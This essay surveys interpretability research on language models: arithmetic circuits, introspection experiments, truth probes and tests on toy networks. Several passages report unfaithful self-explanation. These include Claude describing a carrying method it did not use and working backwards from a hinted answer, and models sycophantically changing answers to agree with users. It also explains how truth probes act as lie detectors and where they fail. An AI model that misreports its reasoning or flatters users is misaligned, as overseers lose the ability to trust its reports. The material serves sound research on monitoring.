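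Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945. Changing a feature had similar effects on the substitute and the original one layer later, but the effects diverged over further layers.

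### Two paths to 95

To interpret the features for addition, the team ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Another path estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer.

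The pair features work like entries in a memorized addition table, and the network needs some step of this kind. A feature is active when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A single feature that detected every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which use the same four numbers. If the first two both exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network can avoid this by detecting particular pairs first and combining the results in a later layer.

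Interventions supported the division into two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path shut down but the estimate was mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact answers the model gives under such interventions. The 98 could be explained by 9 + 9 ending in 8, but the same reasoning from 6 + 6 would predict 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, and the model answered 91.

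The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are numbered by years since 1959, so predicting the year of publication amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which a memorized answer to "36 + 59" could not explain.

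### The model's own explanation

When the team asked how it had got 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before.

The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 with the 9. But in the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the carried 1, and leaving it out would give 85. The traced circuit gets the tens digit from an estimate of the whole sum, so it doesn't need to carry the 1.

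Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch comes from how the model learned. It learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them. That text doesn't describe how to add inside a transformer, so the model developed its own method during training.

The graph shows only part of the computation, so it could have missed a carry. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), linear probes could detect carries in the activations of another model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. But activations would probably correlate with carries in any network that adds correctly, even one that doesn't carry. The graph does show a way of reaching the answer that Claude's explanation leaves out, though it doesn't prove that Claude never carries.

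### Many small rules or a helix

Two studies give seemingly incompatible accounts of how other models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J-6B and two sizes of Llama 3. They ranked the MLP units by their effect on the answer and found that about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic.

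Most of these units follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one unit activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other units respond to properties such as an even first number. Each unit raises the score of the correct answer, 158, only a little, but together they make it the most probable. The team's software classified 91% of the 3,200 most influential units for each operation as following at least one such rule. Disabling the units for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a robust algorithm.

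Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked instead at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers. The activations for a number a are close to a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The cosine and sine place the number *a* on a circle that repeats every T numbers, and the linear term *a* stretches the circles into a kind of helix. Two numbers on a circle can be added by adding their angles, as on a clock. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle for T = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

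The circle for 100 would be enough by itself if the model could read it precisely, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the circle for 10. A noisy network could get the rough size from the circle for 100 and the last digit from the circle for 10, much like the two paths in Claude.

To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for a number with values calculated from the helix. The calculated values had about 86% of the effect of the real activations. They could not determine how the MLPs turn the helices for a and b into the one for a + b, though they suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

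The disagreement comes mostly from the level of description. It can't come from the choice of models, because both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A unit that reads the T = 2 part of the helix will respond to even numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a rule about even numbers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found units in Llama 3.1 8B that fit both descriptions. Just 28 units in one layer form separate clusters, each computing the sum for a different period. The model also uses these units for calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

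Some disagreement remains. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude for sums that start with 9, which the circles can't describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that their algorithm may be one of several, since even small networks can solve the same task in different ways. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives another description, with separate groups of units for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, and argues that this is a structured process and more than a set of heuristics.

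The schoolbook method works on numbers of any length, so whether a model's overall method counts as an algorithm matters for new cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that improving a small Llama model's internal representation of numbers did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on sums longer than those it had trained on. The studies by Nikankin and colleagues and by Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers that a model reads as single tokens. Models that read one digit at a time must also combine the digits, and a model that writes out its working can write down the carried digits as a pupil does.

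### How people add

Claude's circuit differs more clearly from the schoolbook method than from what adults do in their heads. Psychologists find that adults recall many one-digit sums from memory, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude has memorized these sums too. Adults also reject 36 + 59 = 195 faster than 36 + 59 = 97, which suggests that they can use approximate size to rule out an answer without working out the sum. They also use taught or improvised procedures, such as adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. The mix of methods varies by person and by sum.

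Claude combines a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit, but people may not add this way. They take longer and make more errors on sums that require a carry, which suggests that they often carry. The traced circuit has no separate step for carrying, and the model runs through the same number of layers for 36 + 59 as for 31 + 52.

Some evidence on people's methods comes from asking them, and people can be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

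Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain such choices using general beliefs about why anyone would make them, so an outsider with the same beliefs would give the same explanation. Claude's explanation about carrying may have a similar origin, since it is the standard account of how anyone adds. But Nisbett and Wilson did not show that people are always wrong about themselves. Someone who carries the one while adding usually has the 1 in mind and can report it, and psychologists can check such reports against response times. For example, people answer faster on sums when they say they remembered the answer.

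### Whether models can report their internal states

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. The corresponding test for a model is whether it can report on itself more accurately than an observer with the same external evidence.

The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results on whether models can report on themselves. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it outperformed a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But models' judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models also fail to report their sampling temperature,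 a setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting, and another model that reads the sentence guesses just as well.

Researchers can plant a state in a model themselves, so that they know what an accurate report of it would be. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the vector to the model's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials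 without an injection.

In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The vectors did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it answer yes. Lindsey warns that the rest of a report, such as a remark that the thought felt too intense, may still be made up.

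*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect an injected concept even when they couldn't reliably name it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common words such as "apple".

The prompt also makes a large difference. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model at first reported 0.3% of them. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. The logit lens showed signs of detection that appeared in the middle layers and faded towards the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise found that models can detect more than they normally report. Suppressing the directions in the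 activations that lead a model to refuse requests improved detection by about 50%.

Two stricter tests found almost no evidence that models can report changes to their internal states. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight open models whether their computation had changed, and compared their answers with sham trials, random changes of similar impact, and an observer that saw only the text. None of the models did better than chance, although their activations contained the information needed to answer. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a planted pain state changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could still decode it at the point where the answer formed. But the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where it did so 2.2 percentage points more often. With training, the model learned to name the state without error.

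These studies used different models, prompts and controls, so their success rates are not directly comparable. They agree, however, that a model can contain information about its state without reporting it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### When an account can be believed

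A model may accurately report that it is a transformer because its training text contained that description. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore also requires a report to be grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes.

They trained models to choose products for fictional characters. One character might choose between washing machines by noise, price and three other attributes, each with a random weight. The training data showed only which product each character preferred, and the weights could not be guessed from common sense. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models for the weights. Plunkett (2025) had already found in *Self-Interpretability* that models could report such weights accurately and that training improved their reports.

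Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was already choosing well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the implied ones. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report weights.

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to the choices and to the reports. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both kinds of model. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The average cosine similarity between the contributions to choices and those to reports was 0.34 in accurate models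 and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. Reports apparently become accurate when they use the same stored information as the choices.

This is good evidence of grounding, but it comes from an artificial setting and concerns weights, which a network can store in one place and use for several tasks. Addition is a series of operations spread over many layers, and the network may keep no record of which ones it performed. A model might therefore report its preferences more accurately than its method of addition.

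Unlike an explanation given afterwards, working that a model writes before its answer can be part of the mechanism, because each written step becomes input for the next. But the written steps may not match what the model computed. When Claude wrote out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of a calculation. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

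A model's account of its processing is credible only if there is evidence that the account depends on the process. Changing the process should change the account, and the model should describe the process more accurately than an observer who sees only the text. Some models' reports of planted concepts and learned preferences have sometimes passed at least one of these tests, but Claude's explanation of its addition has not. A model trained on human explanations would probably describe carrying the one whether or not it had done so, so the description is little evidence that it did.

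## Reading what a model takes to be true from its activations

A model's reports about itself are often unreliable, so some researchers look in its activations for signs of whether it treats a statement as true. This could show when a model writes something that conflicts with its own information. It also tests whether belief, a concept people use to explain one another, applies to a transformer. Early probes seemed to detect truth, but they failed on sentences containing "not". Researchers have since explained much of that failure and found other limits when testing newer models.

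### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they can label with confidence, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). The model reads each statement, and software records the activations of one layer at the end of the sentence, where attention can have gathered information from all the words. The probe receives only these numbers. A linear probe calculates

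p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the activations for true statements generally lie further along it than those for false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

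In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes were small networks with three hidden layers, and the 6,084 statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning about the subject it was tested on. Based on the results, they titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

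Later controls confirm that such probes detect something the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, but did little better than chance when the model's weights were random. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the words of the statements was close to chance on most truth datasets, so wording alone usually doesn't reveal whether a statement is true.

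### Learning without labels

People can label only statements whose truth they know, but a probe would be most useful for statements they can't label. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

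The researchers answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" vector, and do the same for "no", to remove the trace of the answer word itself. They then train a probe to minimize the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

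where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two answers. The first term is small when the outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term requires one of the two to be close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and two outputs of 0.9 give 1.45.

The loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. The model seemed to still have the right answers in its activations, though Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar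 effect, so the prompt may simply have been unfamiliar to the model.

### The same facts with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained very few negations. They rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, an earlier Meta model with 60 layers, and tested them on negated statements like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

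| Test statements | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, plain | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| The same, after adding negated company statements and the plain facts to the training data | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

Scores below 50% mean that the probes mislabeled more than half of the negated statements. These probes must have responded to "not" in some way, because a probe that ignored it would give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same label as "The earth orbits the sun" and would score about 18% on the negated facts.

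Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes detected a property that coincides with truth only in the training data. They compare this to an image classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels a cow on sand as a camel. The property could be "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" or "written in the style of Wikipedia". Using more varied sentences can rule out some of these. Separating "true" from "accepted by the scientific community" is harder, because researchers can label a statement only if its truth is well settled.

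CCS did no better on LLaMA 30b. Its loss was low, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average activation was meant to prevent this, but other differences between the groups can remain, and a probe with a hidden layer can use them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that once the most prominent difference between the answers is removed, the next most prominent one may not reflect knowledge.

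Better normalization would not solve the whole problem. For any property P of a statement x,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the consistency condition as well as a probe for "true".

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for the failure on negation. They found that the activations for a statement about subject i are approximately

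a = μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ_i is the average for that subject, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction that points from false to true in both plain and negated statements. The vector t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

Among plain statements, true and false differ along t_G + t_P, so that is roughly the direction a probe trained only on them will find. Among negated statements, they differ along t_G − t_P. The probe's reading of a true negated statement, relative to the average, is therefore

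(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If the two vectors are equally long, the reading is zero and the probe performs at chance. If t_P is longer, the reading is negative and the probe reverses its answers.

Bürger and colleagues trained a t_G-based classifier on equal numbers of plain and negated statements. In Llama 3 8B, it was 94% accurate on statements about new topics, but logistic regression trained on the same data did just as well. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data, their classifier scored 75% and logistic regression 70%. They also had the model play roles such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The classifier distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

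Levinstein and Herrmann had also added negations to the training data, with much less success. One likely reason is that their training set for the negated facts had only 550 negated statements and about 16,000 plain ones, so getting the negations wrong added little to a probe's training error.

How well a probe handles negation also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes only on plain statements and tested them on negated statements about six subjects. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 by chance. The AUROC never exceeded 0.5 in Llama 2 7B, but it did on four subjects in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. Scoring above chance is only weak evidence of a consistent representation, but the trend suggests that more capable models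 represent truth more consistently.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked the two directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning that it reversed almost every answer, but in the middle layers it classified both kinds well. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in which the model is still combining "not" with the rest of the sentence.

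### Harder tests on newer models

A probe that handles negation may still fail on other kinds of sentences. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on single facts largely failed on these, and so did probes trained on lists of two cities, with an AUROC of 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city sentences themselves reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in another form. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth direction almost completely. The models tested had at most nine billion parameters.

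In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance at detecting what the researchers call sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the domains did well on every one, so the researchers conclude that general and specialized truth directions coexist.

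The label "lying" is debatable. The researchers treat the answer the model gives without seeing the user's opinion as its real belief, but a person who changed their answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate in the subject might have sincerely changed their mind. A truth probe should not flag a sincere change of mind as a lie.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers reversed the readings of a simple factuality probe. They then trained a new probe that gave the right readings with or without that instruction, and replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. By the end, the probe's readings for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?"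 (subjective experiences) had reversed, while those for basic science had hardly changed. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. A representation that meets them would help explain the model's success and let researchers predict the model's behavior.

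Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. The newer probes meet this condition on simple facts. Their failures on counting and arithmetic are harder to judge. If a model can't work out an answer, it has no correct belief for a probe to find, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer those questions.

Coherence requires that a statement and its negation get opposite values, that the representation extends to combinations such as "A and B", and that rephrasing makes no difference. The evidence for it is mixed. Negation now works fairly well. *Social Priors* (2026) describes versions of Qwen3-32B that researchers fine-tuned to accept one description of a world and reject three others. Negating the claims moved the reading along Bürger's general direction as expected in all 12 cases they could test. But *LLM Knowledge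 is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth representations degrade when the presentation of a statement changes superficially, across several model families and kinds of probe.

Uniformity requires one way of reading the representation to work across domains, so that researchers can apply it where they don't know the answer. Transfer across five kinds of truth is good evidence for this. The direction Ying and colleagues found by training on every domain is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the probe would work on a domain left out of training. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) also questions the assumptions behind existing probes and proposes one with more than two categories. A two-way probe labels every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it.

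The claim that a model uses the information a probe reads has the least support, since a probe can also read information that doesn't affect the model's output. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts come from the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or act on them.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found causal evidence by changing a model's activations along a truth direction while it judged whether a statement was true. Ying and colleagues found that adding specialized directions to the activations made the model favour correct answers, but adding the general direction made it slightly worse. The direction that best meets the uniformity condition may therefore have little influence on the model's answers.

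A stricter test of use would go beyond true-or-false questions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain. If researchers changed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it then recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the representation would be guiding the model's advice as a belief would. Until such tests succeed, it is safer to say that models represent the truth of many simple statements than that researchers have found their beliefs.

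### Whether belief requires a human organisation

Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief as a role that a representation can play. Different systems can fill the same role, as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both regulate a clock. This is a weaker requirement than strong equivalence, because a model and a person could both use information about truth to decide what to say even if they compute it by different algorithms.

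Other researchers think belief requires more. In 2022 Murray Shanahan wrote, in a passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, that a bare language model "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking", because it can't use these concepts in anything like the way people do. An encyclopedia contains the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but nobody who says the encyclopedia knows this means it literally. People check their beliefs against what they see, act on them, keep most of them from day to day, and can usually tell them apart from things they are only pretending. If belief requires all this, an accurate truth direction is not enough to show that a model has beliefs.

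Shanahan argued in part that a system that only predicts words can't be sensitive to whether they are true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people track the truth partly because doing so helps them leave descendants. The probing results support this reply, since a probe can use a model's activations to distinguish true from false statements, even on subjects the probe wasn't trained on.

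The reply doesn't address the point about organisation, which gets some support from the study by Lampinen and colleagues, including Shanahan. They suggest that the readings reverse because the conversation cues the model to play a role. A human actor playing a god still believes he is an actor, but nobody has shown whether the model keeps a comparable record elsewhere in its activations. Experiments could settle that question, but not how much of the human organisation the word "belief" requires.

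Levinstein and Herrmann also urge caution because transformers are "fundamentally different from humans in both structure and function", and they warn of "inherent limitations" in our understanding of the models' internal processes. The caution is sensible, but the difference from humans doesn't establish an inherent limit. The failure on negation, for example, came from researchers' assumption that whatever separates true from false plain statements is the model's general code for truth. Tests on sentences with "not" showed that the assumption was wrong, and Bürger and colleagues replaced it with a formula that explains when such probes fail.

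A classifier trained on brain scans of people reading only plain sentences might make the same mistake and pick up a signal that reverses with "not". Correcting it would probably be harder than in a model, where, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, researchers can read and change any activation and start the model again from the same state.

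## Testing the methods on networks whose workings are known

Researchers have no complete account of how a large language model or a brain works to check their interpretations against. But they can test their methods on networks where they know the right answer, either because the network is small enough to examine exhaustively or because they built it or its data. Several common methods have done badly on such tests, mostly because they support wrong answers as well as right ones.

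### One task, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which counting returns to zero on reaching a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 5 = 1. Many of their networks learned to add numbers modulo 59 without error.

The networks they analysed most closely place the numbers on a circle, as Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in language models. A number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the number at which counting restarts, and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbours lie. With p = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 8 is at 240°, or (−0.50, −0.87), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.50).

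Networks that use the Clock algorithm add the two angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

For 8 and 5 this gives (0.87, 0.50), which is at 30°, the position of 1.

Networks that use the Pizza algorithm average the two points:

x = (cos wa + cos wb)/2,  y = (sin wa + sin wb)/2.

For 8 and 5 the average is (−0.68, −0.18), a point inside the circle at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoint on the same line through the centre, which runs from 15° to 195°. The lines for the different answers divide the disc like slices of a pizza. To tell which line the midpoint is on, the network roughly doubles the angle, which turns both 15° and 195° into 30°. A simple version needs only absolute values:

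u = |x| − |y|,  v = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

The result, (0.50, 0.26), points to 27°, which is closer to the angle for 1 than to the angle for any other number. Zhong and colleagues' networks use a more elaborate version of this step.

The Clock requires the network to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. The Pizza requires only sums and absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the attention. A network whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value learned the Pizza, and one with ordinary attention learned the Clock. When they blended the two designs, the learned algorithm changed abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share for this change to occur.

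Both algorithms give the right answer, but they differ in how strongly they favour it. The score for a possible answer c is

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor in the Pizza depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On the twelve-hour clock it is 0.97 for 7 + 6, 0.71 for 8 + 5 and 0.26 for 10 + 3, although all three sums equal 1. For opposite numbers such as 9 and 3 it is zero, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

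They used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied among sums whose inputs were equally far apart, and divided this by how much it varied overall. The ratio was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the one with ordinary attention. They also checked whether small changes to the vectors for a and b would affect a score in the same way, as they should in the Pizza algorithm. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

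When single circles in the Pizza network were isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock could have taken 75% for a good fit and reported the wrong algorithm. There are also other ways to solve the task, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers that mastered it used circles at all.

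### Whether the algorithms are really different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two designs learn different algorithms. They examined the inputs to the first MLP layer in hundreds of networks, grouping units by the circle they responded to. These inputs formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza algorithm, in both designs and in a "Clock" network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

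Their own statistics are less clear-cut. The two designs differed slightly but significantly in where their units responded most strongly. They differed far more on Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether a and b affect the scores in the same way, although some individual networks overlapped. There is good evidence that both designs form a disc at one point in the network, but the claim that they run the same algorithm goes beyond that.

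*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers a more abstract description that covers both. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In this account, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and a few circles together leave only one. Claude's method of combining a last digit with a rough estimate is loosely similar.

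As with the two Fibonacci programs, whether the networks share an algorithm depends partly on the level of description. They might both combine several rough clues while computing each clue differently. In Zhong and colleagues' account, both kinds of network place numbers on circles, so comparing only those representations would not reveal how the networks' later steps differ.

### Recovering a known model

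Methods that compare models with people can be tested too. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, took 20 neural networks trained on images and fitted each to 4.5 million human judgments. In each trial a person had seen three photographs and picked the odd one out. A fitted table of weights, W, transformed the vector that a network computed for each photograph. The researchers calculated the similarity S of two photographs from their transformed vectors, much as a transformer matches a query with a key. The predicted probability that a person picks photograph a is

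exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)],

so a is the likeliest choice when b and c are the most similar pair. T sets how random the choices are. The researchers adjusted it so that simulated answers varied as much as people's.

One fitted network then generated artificial answers, and the researchers fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch. The network that had generated the answers should be the best at predicting new ones. The researchers repeated this 30 times with each network as the source. With 100,000 answers to fit, the source network predicted best less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it still predicted best less than 80% of the time. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. The errors were also systematic, with one network often predicting best on answers that another had generated.

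Fitting can hide a difference between two networks. Suppose both represent objects by colour (red 1, blue −1) and shape (ball 1, brick −1), but the first multiplies colour by 3 and the second multiplies shape by 3. Given a red ball, a red brick and a blue ball, the first network groups the red objects and leaves out the blue ball, while the second groups the balls and leaves out the brick. If W may rescale each number, it can turn either network's vectors into the other's, and both will then predict the same choices perfectly.

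The real networks differed in more complicated ways, but the problem was similar. Networks whose representations changed most when fitted to the human judgments were generally harder to recover. Limiting every network to 500 dimensions, so that each had the same number of weights to fit, did not help. Without fitting, the networks were easier to tell apart but predicted people's judgments less well.

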